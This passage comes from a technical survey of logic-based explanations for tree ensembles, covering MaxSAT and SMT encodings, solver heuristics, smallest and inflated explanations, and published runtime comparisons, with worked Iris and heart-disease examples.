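With petal length fixed at 1.4, the search against versicolor finds two cores. Because the petal length is below 2.45, L₁ is true and L₂ is false, which violates the soft clauses ¬L₁ and L₂, with weights 0.72284 and 0.41527. A flower with narrow sepals and narrow petals can satisfy the other six soft clauses. The minimum violated weight is therefore 1.13811, and the lead is 1.05652 − 1.13811 = −0.08159, as before.

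When petal length is free and the other three measurements keep their values, the sepal width of 3.5 rules out L₃ and L₅, which falsifies soft clauses with a total weight of 0.36131 + 0.27994 = 0.64125. It also requires either L₇ or L₈ to be true, so ¬L₇ and ¬L₈ form a core together with the sepal width. The smaller of their weights is 0.06659, which brings the total to 0.70784. The remaining clauses can hold if petal length is at least 3. Versicolor then leads setosa by 1.05652 − 0.70784 = 0.34868, so the deletion algorithm must keep petal length.

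A core may involve only a few leaves, whereas the SMT solver has to wait for every tree to reach a leaf. Each core also lowers the rival's best possible lead for the rest of the search. When RC2 relaxes a core, it adds variables that count how many of the core's clauses fail, so it creates them only for leaves that have come into conflict, not for all 800. Ignatiev and colleagues credit these variables for the method's efficiency.

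### Changes to the solver

Computing one AXp can take dozens of entailment checks, and each check can involve one MaxSAT problem per rival class. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore modified RC2 to reuse work from earlier calls and to stop before it reaches the optimum.

Their program creates one MaxSAT solver per rival class and reuses it throughout the explanation. It passes the fixed feature values as assumptions, which can change between calls without discarding the clauses the solver has derived. The cores also contain the assumptions used in each proof. With all four Iris measurements fixed, for instance, the solvers might refute both rivals using cores that contain only petal length. The program could then free the other three features together, without testing each one.

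This can save many checks. In the published results, an explanation took an average of three checks on *ann-thyroid*, which has 21 features, and eight on *divorce*, which has 54. On *pendigits* it seems to have saved none, since the average was 17 checks for 16 features.

The program also reuses the cores. The core made up of ¬L₁ and the petal length of 1.4 remains valid in every later check that keeps petal length fixed. Some cores depend on earlier ones, because the variables introduced for one core can appear in another. For each core, a separate SAT solver stores an implication from everything the core depends on to a new variable. At the start of a check, the program uses propagation alone to find the cores that still apply, in an order that respects their dependencies, avoiding a full SAT call for each one.

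Decimal weights can also slow the solver. The core with ¬L₇ and ¬L₈ used up the weight of ¬L₈ but left ¬L₇ with 0.40355 − 0.06659 = 0.33696. A clause with weight left over can appear in later cores, so a formula whose weights are nearly all different may take a great many rounds. MaxSAT solvers usually deal with this through stratification, in which they consider the heaviest soft clauses first and add lighter groups, or strata, step by step. Two established rules for choosing the strata often fail on tree ensembles, one because its condition is too strict for these weights and the other because it depends on many clauses having the same weight.

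The replacement groups the weights by distance. It goes through them from highest to lowest and keeps a weight in the current stratum if it is closer to that stratum's mean than to the mean of all lower weights. For virginica against setosa, the weights are 0.72452, 0.72284, 0.41645, 0.41527 and 0.16249. The second is almost equal to the first and joins it. The third is 0.307 away from their mean but only 0.128 from the mean of the two weights below it, so it starts a new stratum. The fourth joins the third, and the last forms its own stratum.

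Finally, an entailment check needs only the sign of the maximum. The solver can stop as soon as the cost exceeds the largest conceivable lead, because the rival can no longer win. In the first Iris search this happens at the second core, when the cost reaches 1.13811 and the largest conceivable lead is 1.05652. The solver can also stop at the end of any stratum if its solution gives the rival a lead of zero or more, since that solution is a counterexample.

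Ignatiev and colleagues describe the first stopping rule imprecisely. They let the solver stop when the cost exceeds the rival's maximum score, which is 0.64125 for versicolor. In the second Iris search the cost reaches 0.70784, so a solver following the rule literally would conclude that versicolor cannot win, even though it leads setosa by 0.34868. The correct limit is the sum of the positive terms in the objective, which is 1.05652 here. The 2026 paper repeats the wording.

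### Running times on boosted trees

Ignatiev and colleagues compared the new method with the 2019 SMT encoding on 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 features and 2 to 11 classes. Each XGBoost model had 50 trees per class with a maximum depth of 3 or 4. They explained up to 200 instances per dataset, 3,665 in all, on a dual-core laptop with no time limit. They solved the SMT encoding with Z3. They also tried CPLEX, a commercial integer-programming solver, but left it out because Z3 was much faster.

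MaxSAT took 3.183 seconds per explanation on average, and SMT took 16.672 seconds. The slowest explanation took about 42 seconds with MaxSAT and 1,482 seconds with SMT. Both programs return the same AXp for the same instance. The table shows times in seconds for five hard datasets and three easier ones.

| Dataset | Features | Classes | SMT average | SMT maximum | MaxSAT average | MaxSAT maximum |
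|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| texture | 40 | 11 | 150.86 | 1,481.71 | 24.68 | 40.57 |
| vowel | 13 | 11 | 60.50 | 464.07 | 11.94 | 17.62 |
| spambase | 57 | 2 | 42.78 | 439.87 | 10.13 | 41.87 |
| pendigits | 16 | 10 | 29.45 | 125.78 | 3.99 | 5.57 |
| biodegradation | 41 | 2 | 14.70 | 234.08 | 2.31 | 5.28 |
| sonar | 60 | 2 | 2.01 | 12.50 | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 3 | 0.13 | 2.78 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
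| wine-recognition | 13 | 3 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The overall averages depend heavily on a few datasets. *Texture* alone accounts for about half of the SMT solver's total time, and *texture*, *vowel* and *spambase* together account for 83%. Ignatiev and colleagues report an average speedup of five to ten times. That fits several of the harder datasets, but on *ann-thyroid* and *wine-recognition* the two approaches' average times are nearly equal.

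The more useful gain may be a more predictable running time. For the same *texture* model, the SMT solver took from 13 seconds to 25 minutes depending on the instance, while MaxSAT took between 10 and 41 seconds, even though its formula was much larger, with 82,625 clauses against 4,576 SMT assertions.

Anchor averaged 10.225 seconds on the same instances, with a maximum of 508 seconds. But it was the fastest of the three methods on 56% of the *vowel* instances and 48% of those in *texture* and *spambase*.

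Summed scores still take much longer to explain than majority votes. On *spambase*, RFxpl took 0.11 seconds on average to explain a majority-vote forest of 100 trees, while MaxSAT took 10.13 seconds on the boosted model. On *texture*, the figures are 0.93 and 24.68 seconds. The models also differ in the depth and number of their trees, so the voting rule may not account for the whole gap.

In 2026 Izza and colleagues measured the incremental solver's contribution by switching it off. The incremental version was faster on 98.6% of the instances, with an average speedup factor of 2.6. They also report that 75% of the instances sped up by a factor of at least 2.6 and 90% by more than 3.5. These statements can't both be true, because any instance that sped up by more than 3.5 also sped up by at least 2.6. The figures are probably percentiles, meaning that 75% of the instances sped up by at most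 2.6 and 90% by at most 3.5.

The test disables the reuse of both derived clauses and cores, so it doesn't show which matters more. Neither paper reports a separate test of stratification or early termination. Reuse typically gives a two- or threefold gain, which is smaller than the sixfold difference between SMT and MaxSAT on *texture*, so some of MaxSAT's advantage probably comes from the core-guided search itself, stratification or early termination.

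### Weighted-vote forests

RFxpl works only for majority votes. In *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025) presented a MaxSAT encoding for all three kinds of ensemble. They knew of no earlier propositional encoding for weighted votes, and note that their code had been public since November 2022.

The extension requires few additions. Copying each tree once per class, as in the first section, turns a weighted-vote forest into a boosted model. The copies have the same paths, so they can share leaf variables, and the description of the trees does not have to grow with the number of classes. The weight of a leaf in the objective is the rival class's probability at that leaf minus the predicted class's probability.

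Take the earlier flower with sepal length 5.1, sepal width 2.75, petal length 1.4 and petal width 0.8, which the weighted-vote Iris forest classifies as versicolor. Suppose only petal width stays fixed. The rivals do best on a flower with short, wide sepals and long petals, which reaches these leaves:

| Tree | Conditions at the leaf | Setosa − versicolor | Virginica − versicolor |
|---|---|---|---|
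| 1 | sepal length ≤ 5.55, sepal width > 2.75 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | petal width > 0.75, petal length > 4.75 | −0.166 | 0.667 |
| 3 | petal width between 0.75 and 1.65 | −0.904 | −0.809 |
| Total | | −0.070 | −0.142 |

Neither of the other classes can match versicolor's total score, so {petal width} is an AXp. With majority voting, the same trees also classify the original flower as versicolor, but petal width alone is no longer enough to explain the prediction. For the flower in the table, the trees vote for setosa, virginica and versicolor, and the tie goes to setosa. An explanation under majority voting must also include either petal length or sepal width.

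A majority-vote forest can be encoded the same way after applying the reductions in the first section. It grows only linearly when converted to a weighted-vote forest but can grow more when converted to a boosted model, though parts of the copied trees often collapse. For example, the setosa copy of the first Iris tree loses its test on petal width because both of that test's leaves score 0.

Vote counts tie more often than decimal scores, so the exact test for a rival class that loses ties is whether it leads by at least one vote, rather than at least zero.

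In their 2026 experiments, Izza and colleagues computed AXps and ordinary CXps with RFxpl for majority-vote forests and with MaxSAT for boosted trees and weighted-vote forests. The tests covered 31 datasets with up to 64 features and 11 classes. The weighted-vote forests had 50 trees per class with a maximum depth of 3 to 6, and each explanation had a 300-second time limit.

MaxSAT found AXps for these forests within a minute, including on datasets where SMT reached the limit. Even on *karhunen*, *pendigits* and *texture*, which have ten or eleven classes, it took less than 30 seconds. Izza and colleagues describe MaxSAT as several times faster than SMT on average.

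CXps took less time than that on most instances:

| Ensemble | Solver | Average CXp size | Average time (s) | Median time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote forests | SAT | 3.00 | 0.31 | – |
| Boosted trees | MaxSAT | 1.88 | 1.30 | 0.40 |
| Weighted-vote forests | MaxSAT | 3.31 | 3.51 | 1.00 |

Finding a smallest CXp takes longer and requires a different objective.

### Which rival to try first

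With more than two classes, an entailment check goes through the rivals one by one. It ends as soon as one of them reaches a lead of zero or more. If the fixed features do guarantee the prediction, it has to refute every rival, and the order makes no difference to the number of calls. (The 2026 paper's text reverses the signs and says that a single *negative* maximum proves the entailment. Its pseudocode has the correct test.)

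The order matters most for CXps. The search for a CXp moves from one counterexample to the next as it fixes more features. Izza and colleagues observed that the counterexamples for an instance usually belong to just two or three rival classes and come in long runs of the same class.

They therefore give each class an activity score, which rises when the class wins and decays over time, and try the most active class first. The idea comes from VSIDS, a rule that SAT solvers use to choose the next variable. They suspect that simply moving the latest winner to the front would often work just as well. The solver also starts from the values of the previous counterexample, so it may need to change only a few of them to find the next one.

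Turning these heuristics off shows a large effect on three of the harder datasets. Times are averages per CXp for boosted trees.

| Dataset | Classes | Without the heuristics (s) | With them (s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waveform-40 | 3 | 24.36 | 3.54 | 6.9 |
| waveform-21 | 3 | 19.44 | 2.59 | 7.5 |
| karhunen | 10 | 12.71 | 4.40 | 2.9 |

On simpler datasets the speedup was often around two. Izza and colleagues attribute the gains to trying recent winners first, which reduces the number of MaxSAT calls. But the waveform datasets have only two rivals per instance, so a better order can save at most one of the two calls in each check. A sevenfold gain means the avoided calls are much slower than the others, or that reusing the previous counterexample accounts for much of the speedup. The first explanation is plausible, because proving that a rival can never win is often harder than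 finding an input on which it does. The published figures do not separate the two effects.

### Where SMT remains competitive

SMT is competitive on easy problems. It was the fastest method for 80% of the instances on *ann-thyroid* and 42% on *wine-recognition*, although the difference on *wine-recognition* was a few hundredths of a second.

SMT does better on CXps than on AXps. For datasets with two classes, where a CXp often consists of a single feature, Izza and colleagues found SMT competitive with MaxSAT and sometimes faster, on both boosted trees and weighted-vote forests. They explain that most checks in the search for a CXp find a counterexample, and an SMT solver can start the next check from it, whereas the search for an AXp involves many proofs that no counterexample exists, after which the solver often has to start over. With more features and classes, SMT increasingly reached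 the 300-second limit on CXps too, while MaxSAT finished.

An SMT formula can also include other conditions on the scores, such as the minimum confidence that Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha add to an explanation. The MaxSAT objective could also be used to compute that minimum, because for two classes the weakest total is found by the same kind of optimization. The solver would then have to run to the optimum, whereas an ordinary entailment check can stop early.

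## 2022–2026: Shorter explanations and cheaper ones

The deletion algorithm finds an AXp for any tree ensemble, but it needs a solver call at each step and may not find the shortest one. Researchers have worked on both problems since 2022. Examining each tree separately requires no solver but can leave unneeded features in the explanation, while searching for the smallest explanation takes longer than deletion.

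### Fixing the votes of a majority

Checking whether a set of fixed feature values guarantees a single tree's vote takes one pass over the tree's leaves. Audemard and colleagues used this test to define a kind of explanation that is easier to compute for majority-vote forests with two classes. A *majoritary reason* is a minimal set of feature values that fixes the votes of a strict majority of the trees (at least floor(m/2) + 1 out of m), each taken separately.

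Those trees outvote the others on every matching input, so a majoritary reason is always a weak AXp. It may still contain features that an AXp would leave out. Consider three trees over two yes-or-no features:

- Tree 1 votes yes when x₁ = 1.
- Tree 2 votes yes when x₂ = 1.
- Tree 3 votes yes when x₂ = 0.

For the instance (1, 1), trees 1 and 2 vote yes and tree 3 votes no. Trees 2 and 3 always cast opposite votes, so the prediction depends only on x₁, and {x₁} is the only AXp. A majoritary reason must guarantee yes votes from at least two trees, and x₁ = 1 guarantees only tree 1's. The second has to come from tree 2, which requires x₂ = 1. The only majoritary reason is therefore {x₁, x₂}, although x₂ has no effect on the forest's output.

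A majoritary reason can contain any number of unneeded features. Suppose tree 2 votes yes when x₂ to x₁₀₀ are all 1, and tree 3 always votes the opposite of tree 2. For the instance where every feature is 1, {x₁} is still the only AXp, but the only majoritary reason contains all 100 features.

The small example also contradicts the paper's remark that a majoritary reason is always a prime implicant of at least one of the trees it fixes. Here x₁ alone fixes tree 1 and x₂ alone fixes tree 2, so {x₁, x₂} is a prime implicant of neither. The definition also doesn't cover ties, which can occur when the number of trees is even. These forests predict no on a tie, without a strict majority of no votes, so the instance has no majoritary reason.

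Audemard and colleagues find a majoritary reason with a greedy version of the deletion algorithm. It starts with all features fixed and tries freeing each in turn, leaving it free if the remaining fixed features still guarantee the votes of a majority of the trees. Each check takes a single pass over the trees, so the total time is at most proportional to the number of features times the size of the forest. By contrast, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an AXp for every forest unless P = NP.

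### Searching for the shortest majoritary reason

As with AXps, the order of deletion affects the length of the result. Audemard and colleagues find a shortest majoritary reason with partial MaxSAT, in which all soft clauses have the same weight. The formula needs two kinds of variable. Let fᵢ mean that feature i belongs to the explanation, and yₜ that the explanation guarantees the vote of tree t. Every path to a leaf with the opposite vote gives a hard clause:

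yₜ → (the disjunction of fᵢ over the features i whose values in the instance violate the path)

A cardinality constraint requires at least floor(m/2) + 1 of the yₜ to be true. The soft clauses are ¬fᵢ for every feature, so the solver leaves out as many features as it can. (The paper uses each feature's own variable in place of fᵢ, but the clauses are otherwise the same.)

All three trees vote Yes for the heart-disease patient who weighs 80. With the features numbered 1 to 4 as before, the paths to No give six clauses.

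| Tree | Path to No | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear arteries | y₁ → f₁ |
| 1 | blocked arteries, no chest pain | y₁ → f₃ |
| 2 | good circulation | y₂ → f₂ |
| 2 | poor circulation, weight at most 75 | y₂ → f₄ |
| 3 | good circulation, clear arteries | y₃ → f₁ ∨ f₂ |
| 3 | poor circulation, no chest pain | y₃ → f₃ |

At least two of the three votes must be certain. Trees 1 and 3 together require features 1 and 3, trees 2 and 3 require features 2, 3 and 4, and trees 1 and 2 require all four. The first set is the smallest, so the solver returns {blocked arteries, chest pain}.

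To find a shortest majoritary reason, the solver searches for the explanation itself, rather than for a counterexample as in an entailment check. The path clauses already account for every input that could change a tree's vote. The decision version of the problem is therefore NP-complete, one level of the polynomial hierarchy below finding a smallest AXp.

### Why the shortcut gave shorter explanations

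Audemard and colleagues tested these methods on 15 datasets with two classes. They trained ten forests per dataset, with trees of depth at most 8, and explained 25 random instances per forest. Each explanation had a ten-minute limit. The paper plots the results for three datasets:

- *placement*, about whether students get jobs, with 13 features and 25 trees
- *gisette*, about handwritten digits, with 5,000 features and 85 trees
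- *dorothea*, about molecules, with 100,000 features and 71 trees

The lengths count yes-or-no threshold tests rather than table columns, so one measurement can appear several times in an explanation, which is why explanations for *placement* can have dozens of elements. The printed formulas also have no clauses linking different thresholds of the same measurement, so they would allow, for example, a petal length below 2.45 but not below 3. The missing clauses can lengthen both AXps and majoritary reasons.

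Majoritary reasons took less time to compute than AXps and were usually slightly shorter. On *gisette*, both kinds of explanation contained roughly 250 to 330 tests. The search for a shortest majoritary reason finished on *placement* but ran out of time on *gisette* and *dorothea*. For those two datasets, Audemard and colleagues used a solver that keeps improving its best solution. After ten seconds, it had often found an explanation considerably shorter than the AXp.

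Majoritary reasons can be shorter than the AXps in this experiment because the program that computed the AXps did not minimize their size. Every majoritary reason contains an AXp, so the smallest AXp is never longer than the shortest majoritary reason, but other AXps can be. For the patient who weighs 80, the deletion algorithm with the order 1 to 4 returns the AXp with three features, while the shortest majoritary reason has two.

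The experiment also favored ordinary majoritary reasons because Audemard and colleagues ran the greedy algorithm in 50 random orders and kept the shortest result, but computed only one AXp per instance. A fairer test would try several orders for AXps too. One could also run the exact deletion algorithm on the majoritary reason to get an AXp of the same length or shorter. The measurements are therefore better evidence for trying many orders than for using majoritary reasons.

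In *Computing Improved Explanations for Random Forests*, Bounia and Setitra (2025) compared greedily found majoritary reasons with the shortest ones on 20 datasets. Across the datasets, the greedy reasons averaged 58.8 tests and the shortest 28.8. Finding the shortest took an average of 0.02 to 22 seconds, depending on the dataset, but they had limited the number of trees to keep the formulas manageable.

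### Larger majorities and user preferences

Bounia and Setitra also introduced *k-majoritary reasons*, which fix the votes of at least k trees instead of a bare majority. Here k cannot exceed the number of trees that vote for the prediction on the instance. They find the shortest such reason using the same formula with a higher threshold in the cardinality constraint.

They describe these explanations as more robust, which makes sense if the forest may change. In a forest of 25 trees, a set that guarantees 16 votes still guarantees a majority after any three trees change. If the forest stays the same, the extra votes don't make the prediction more certain, because 13 already guarantee it.

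In the paper's table, k-majoritary reasons are longer than majoritary reasons on all 20 datasets, although the paper's conclusion describes them as more compact. The k-majoritary reasons average 62.3 tests when found greedily and 30.2 at their shortest. The shortest k-majoritary reason can never be shorter than the shortest majoritary reason, since any set of tests that fixes k votes also fixes a majority. Requiring the larger majority adds little length, though, and the running times are nearly the same.

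Bounia and Setitra shorten explanations further by requiring only that a majority of the trees each keep their vote on at least a fraction δ of the inputs that match the explanation. The forest as a whole may keep its prediction on a smaller fraction. For example, if two of three trees each vote yes on 70% of the matching inputs and the third never does, the forest may predict yes on only 40% of them.

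Another extension adds the user's preferences. Izza and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Audemard's group expressed such preferences as logical constraints on majoritary reasons. If a user wants an explanation without the arteries, for example, adding the hard clause ¬f₁ to the MaxSAT formula above excludes them, and the solver returns circulation, chest pain and weight instead. Giving a feature's soft clause a higher weight would discourage that feature without ruling it out.

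### Adding up the worst scores of boosted trees

Boosted trees have no votes to fix, but a similar shortcut works on their scores. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Trees*, introduced *tree-specific explanations*. Once some features are fixed, each tree has a lowest and a highest score among the leaves that an input can still reach. A set of features passes the test if, for every rival class,

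Σ (lowest score of each tree of the predicted class) > Σ (highest score of each tree of the rival)

A tree-specific explanation is a minimal set that passes the test. This definition appears in the software documentation of CRIL, the computer science laboratory in Lens where the group works. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) restates it in a logic-programming language that has built-in minimum, maximum and sum operations.

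With two classes and a single total per input, the test for the positive class is whether the trees' lowest scores add up to more than 0. In the three-tree example, let each tree score 1 for yes and −1 for no. With only x₁ fixed, the lowest scores are 1, −1 and −1, which add up to −1, so {x₁} fails the test. Even so, the real total is always 1, because trees 2 and 3 cannot both score −1 on the same input. Fixing x₂ as well gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which passes. The tree-specific explanation is therefore {x₁, x₂}, the same as the majoritary reason.

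The test is exact when a single input can reach all the worst leaves at once. This happens in the small boosted Iris model when petal length is fixed at 1.4. One flower can reach the highest-scoring leaves of both versicolor trees, so the test computes versicolor's true maximum score, which is below setosa's score. The set {petal length} therefore passes the test and is both a tree-specific explanation and an AXp.

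Fixing more features can only raise the lowest scores and reduce the highest ones, so a single pass of deletions is enough. Each check takes time linear in the size of the model. The result can still be much longer than an AXp and may include every feature, as it does in the three-tree example.

A tree-specific explanation always guarantees the prediction, so an exact program can start deleting tests from that explanation instead of from the full instance. If the fast pass cuts 1,000 tests to 60, the exact program needs at most 60 entailment checks. In the three-tree example, the exact program then removes x₂, which is unnecessary.

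The 2023 paper by Audemard and colleagues reports that this combination saves computing time on various datasets. Izza and colleagues call the gains modest. They report that adding the fast pass to the MaxSAT program for boosted trees typically saves a few seconds, and more on large two-class datasets with thousands of yes-or-no features. A few seconds is not trivial for a program that averaged 3.2 seconds per explanation in its 2022 tests. But the program already uses unsatisfiable cores to free several features at once, so a first pass has less time to save.

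The approach also extends to regression, where the model predicts a number, such as a house price, instead of a class. In *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Regression Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2023) let the user choose an interval around the prediction, and the explanation guarantees that the output stays inside it. The same worst-score test applies to both ends of the interval. The lowest scores must add up to at least the lower end, and the highest to at most the upper end.

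The exact second phase uses mixed-integer linear programming, which optimizes over linear constraints with some whole-number variables. The paper reports that the method is practical on models with many Boolean conditions. Izza and colleagues object that the paper does not compare it with SMT or MaxSAT, and they report that SMT was faster than integer programming in their own earlier tests on tree ensembles.

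### Are the cheap explanations good enough?

Izza and colleagues classify majoritary reasons and tree-specific explanations as weak AXps. They think the worst-score method is best seen as preprocessing for an exact program, since it does not guarantee a minimal result. They also warn against confusing a shortest majoritary reason with an AXp.

Audemard and colleagues call majoritary reasons "weak forms of abductive explanations" in a 2021 preprint of their paper, and they acknowledge in the published version that these reasons may contain irrelevant features. They still recommend majoritary reasons as explanations in their own right, because a fast algorithm finds them, they guarantee the prediction, and they were often shorter than AXps in the experiments. The CRIL documentation gives similar reasons for using tree-specific explanations, which are much easier to compute than AXps and still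 guarantee the prediction.

The harm done by unneeded features depends on what the reader wants to know. For someone who wants a rule to rely on, an extra condition only narrows the range of inputs the rule covers. Extra features are a more serious problem for someone checking which features the model uses. If x₂ in the three-tree forest were gender, both faster methods would list it, while an AXp would leave it out because changing it can never change the forest's decision.

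Exact minimization is also often fast enough to be practical. RFxpl usually needs less than a second for a forest of 100 trees, and in the 2022 experiments Audemard and colleagues computed AXps even for *dorothea*, which has 100,000 features. When a solver can finish, it is better to start from the easily computed explanation and remove what is unnecessary. Stopping at the easily computed explanation is most justified for models on which the exact checks time out.

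### Smallest abductive explanations

Izza and colleagues find a smallest AXp with the hitting-set method described in the first section, adapted from a 2015 algorithm for smallest unsatisfiable subsets. When a candidate set fails the entailment check, their version gets more information from the counterexample by fixing further features one by one, as long as a counterexample still exists. The features left free form a new CXp, which the program adds to the list.

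The first counterexample for the patient weighing 80 might differ from the patient in all four features, which shows only that an explanation must contain at least one of them. If the program fixes arteries, circulation and weight in turn, the prediction can still change, but not once the program also fixes chest pain. The resulting CXp is {chest pain}, so every later candidate must include chest pain.

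If the search runs out of time, it still gives a lower bound on the size of an AXp. Every AXp must hit all the CXps on the list, so none can be smaller than the latest minimum hitting set. For example, if a user already has an AXp with nine features and the bound is seven, the smallest AXp has at most two fewer features.

In the 2022 experiments, Audemard and colleagues found a smallest AXp within ten minutes for only 10 instances, all from *compas*. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva had more success in 2019 with boosted trees on five small datasets, the hardest of which, *german*, took about a minute per explanation. Izza and colleagues' main experiments in 2026 covered smallest CXps but not smallest AXps.

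### Smallest contrastive explanations

A smallest CXp is easier to find because one counterexample is enough to show that a set of features can change the prediction. For each rival class k, Izza and colleagues solve one optimization problem:

minimize the number of features i with xᵢ ≠ vᵢ

subject to the hard clauses for the trees and (total of class k) − (total of the predicted class) > 0

The smallest solution over all rival classes is a smallest CXp. A program can solve these problems in parallel, or one after another while requiring each solution to be smaller than the best so far. For more than two classes, the constraint as printed always requires the rival to have a strict lead. In a majority-vote forest, a rival that wins ties needs only an equal number of votes, so the constraint for such a rival should be "≥".

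For the patient weighing 80, the CXps are {chest pain}, {blocked arteries, circulation} and {blocked arteries, weight}. An ordinary search that fixes chest pain first returns one of the two-feature CXps, while the optimization finds {chest pain}.

Because the objective now counts features, the comparison of scores must go back into the hard constraints. For boosted trees and weighted-vote forests, this comparison is a pseudo-Boolean constraint, which the 2022 MaxSAT method was designed to avoid. Izza and colleagues compared RC2 with OR-Tools, an optimization package that can handle such constraints directly. OR-Tools was faster on nearly all datasets for boosted trees and scaled better on large weighted-vote forests. Some RC2 runs on boosted trees came close to the ten-minute limit. An SMT version did not scale in preliminary tests.

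The table compares smallest CXps with ordinary ones on the 31 datasets of the 2026 study. All figures are averages.

| Ensemble | Ordinary size | Smallest size | Ordinary time (s) | Smallest time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote forests | 3.00 | 1.79 | 0.31 | 1.55 |
| Weighted-vote forests | 3.31 | 1.66 | 3.51 | 18.10 |
| Boosted trees | 1.88 | 1.52 | 1.30 | 4.30 |

Izza and colleagues summarize the results as explanations that are 40–50% shorter but take three to five times as long to compute. Explanations were shorter for both random forests and boosted trees, but only by about 19% for boosted trees. In 82.6% of boosted-tree instances, the ordinary CXp already had the smallest possible size. The median time for boosted trees still rose from 0.40 to 2.62 seconds, so many users would wait longer for an explanation of the same length.

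The main benefit of computing smallest CXps is that it avoids very long explanations. For boosted trees, the share of CXps with five or more features fell from 7.5% to 0.7%. In weighted-vote forests, 6.3% of ordinary CXps had at least ten features, while none of the smallest CXps had more than ten. The average on *karhunen* dropped from 8.14 features to 1.46. However, the running time for weighted-vote forests increased almost a hundredfold on *spectf* and *wpbc*.

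The smallest CXp for weighted-vote forests has a median size of one feature, so a program could avoid some of these searches by first trying to change each feature alone, which needs no solver. It would turn to optimization only if no single change is enough to change the prediction.

### Counterfactuals that hold for more than one input

A CXp specifies which features to change but not their new values. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) introduces the *conjunctive counterfactual explanation*, which specifies the features to change, their new values, and a set of other features that must stay as they are. When these conditions hold, the model is guaranteed to predict the new class whatever the remaining features are.

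The computation first finds a CXp and a counterexample that differs from the instance on exactly those features. It then computes an AXp for the counterexample's prediction. This AXp contains every feature in the CXp. If it left one out, that feature could return to its original value without changing the new class, so the CXp would not be minimal. The other features in the AXp must stay fixed.

For the original heart-disease patient, who weighs 70, one CXp is {blocked arteries}. The counterexample is the same patient with clear arteries, whom the forest classifies as No. With clear arteries and a weight of at most 75, trees 1 and 2 always vote No, so {arteries, weight} is an AXp for the new prediction. The counterfactual explanation is to unblock the arteries and keep the weight unchanged, while circulation and chest pain can take any value.

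Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 3,755 predictions by boosted trees. They reused the models and MaxSAT program from 2022 but ran the tests on a newer laptop. All computations in the table finished within the five-minute limit. The size of a counterfactual is the number of changed features.

| Explanation | Average size | Average time (s) | Median time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXp | 9.04 | 1.53 | 0.27 |
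| CXp | – | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Conjunctive counterfactual | 1.97 | 2.10 | 0.50 |

Each counterfactual also fixes an average of 8.24 unchanged features, so the full statement is longer than an ordinary AXp.

The paper also tests the much harder task of listing every smallest CXp together with all the combinations of intervals that change the prediction. This search reached the time limit in 428 cases, so finding one smallest change is often practical even when listing them all is not. Among the cases that finished, the median number of combinations was 19 and the maximum was 17,697.

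DiCE, a popular tool that returns individual counterfactual inputs, was faster on the same models, averaging 0.48 seconds. It changed slightly more features, 2.31 on average, and each answer covers only the input it returns.

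## 2020–2026: Compiled circuits and explanations that give ranges of values

For the setosa flower in the small boosted Iris model, the AXp gives the rule "if petal length is 1.4, predict setosa". The model treats all petal lengths below its lowest threshold alike, so "if petal length is below 2.45, predict setosa" is also guaranteed to hold. This rule covers many more flowers and shows where the guarantee ends.

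A range can also extend across thresholds. The same model classifies a flower measuring 5.8, 2.7, 4.0 and 1.2 as versicolor. Its petal length, 4.0, lies between the thresholds 3 and 4.75, but the model predicts versicolor for every petal length from 2.45 up to 4.75, whatever the other measurements.

### Widening the ranges

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, published in its final form in 2024, gave such rules a formal definition. An inflated explanation consists of an AXp X and a set Eᵢ of allowed values for each feature i in X. Each Eᵢ contains the instance's own value vᵢ, and together they guarantee the prediction:

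for all x in the feature space: [xᵢ ∈ Eᵢ for every i in X] → κ(x) = c

The sets must also be maximal, so adding values to any one of them would break the guarantee.

The procedure starts from an AXp and goes through its features one at a time. For each feature, it tries adding the other intervals between thresholds, or the other categories, and repeats the entailment check with the larger set. If the solver finds a counterexample, the procedure removes the interval or category it just added.

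For the versicolor flower, {petal length} is an AXp, and the procedure starts with the interval from 3 to 4.75. It can extend the interval down to 2.45, though only just, because versicolor's lowest score between 2.45 and 3 is −0.40355 and setosa's score is −0.41527. It can't extend the interval below 2.45 because setosa wins there. It also can't add the range from 4.75 to 4.85, where virginica can win if the sepals are wide. The inflated explanation is "petal length at least 2.45 and below 4.75".

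The values allowed for a feature need not form a single range. In the first section, a flower measuring 5.0, 3.0, 4.5 and 1.7 produced a three-way tie in the majority-vote forest, which the tie rule resolved as setosa. The AXp for this prediction contains all four features. If the procedure treats the intervals as separate values, it can widen the condition on petal width to "at most 0.75 or above 1.65". Between those limits, two trees vote versicolor.

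For models without thresholds, the search moves in steps of a fixed size and may stop short of the true limit. In the paper's example, a formula computes a student's grade, and any quiz mark below about 6.67 keeps the grade at B. With steps of 0.2, the search stops at 6.6. This problem does not arise with tree ensembles because their thresholds mark the exact limits.

Widening uses the same check as finding an AXp but runs it more often. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) notes that widening does not change the complexity of the task. If each range must be contiguous, binary search can find the end of a range among 500 thresholds in about nine checks. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) replaces the step-by-step search with an optimization problem whose solution gives how far a feature's range can extend.

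Izza and colleagues tested the procedure on majority-vote forests of 100 trees for 38 datasets, using the SAT encoding from RFxpl. On half of the datasets, an inflated explanation took less than half a second on average. The average over all datasets was 7.11 seconds, but more than half of that comes from *wpbc*, which averaged 144.48 seconds. On 19 datasets, the procedure added at least 100 intervals to an explanation on average. This count doesn't show how much wider the ranges became, because 100 trees can cut a feature into hundreds of narrow intervals. On three datasets with only yes-or-no features, no range could grow, because a feature that may take both values is no longer part of the explanation.

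### Why the order matters

Widening the range of values for one feature can limit how far the range for another can be widened. Suppose a forest decides on loans using two features, missed payments and defaults, each with the value 0, 1 or 2.

- Tree 1 approves if there are no missed payments.
- Tree 2 approves if there are no defaults.
- Tree 3 approves if both numbers are below 2.

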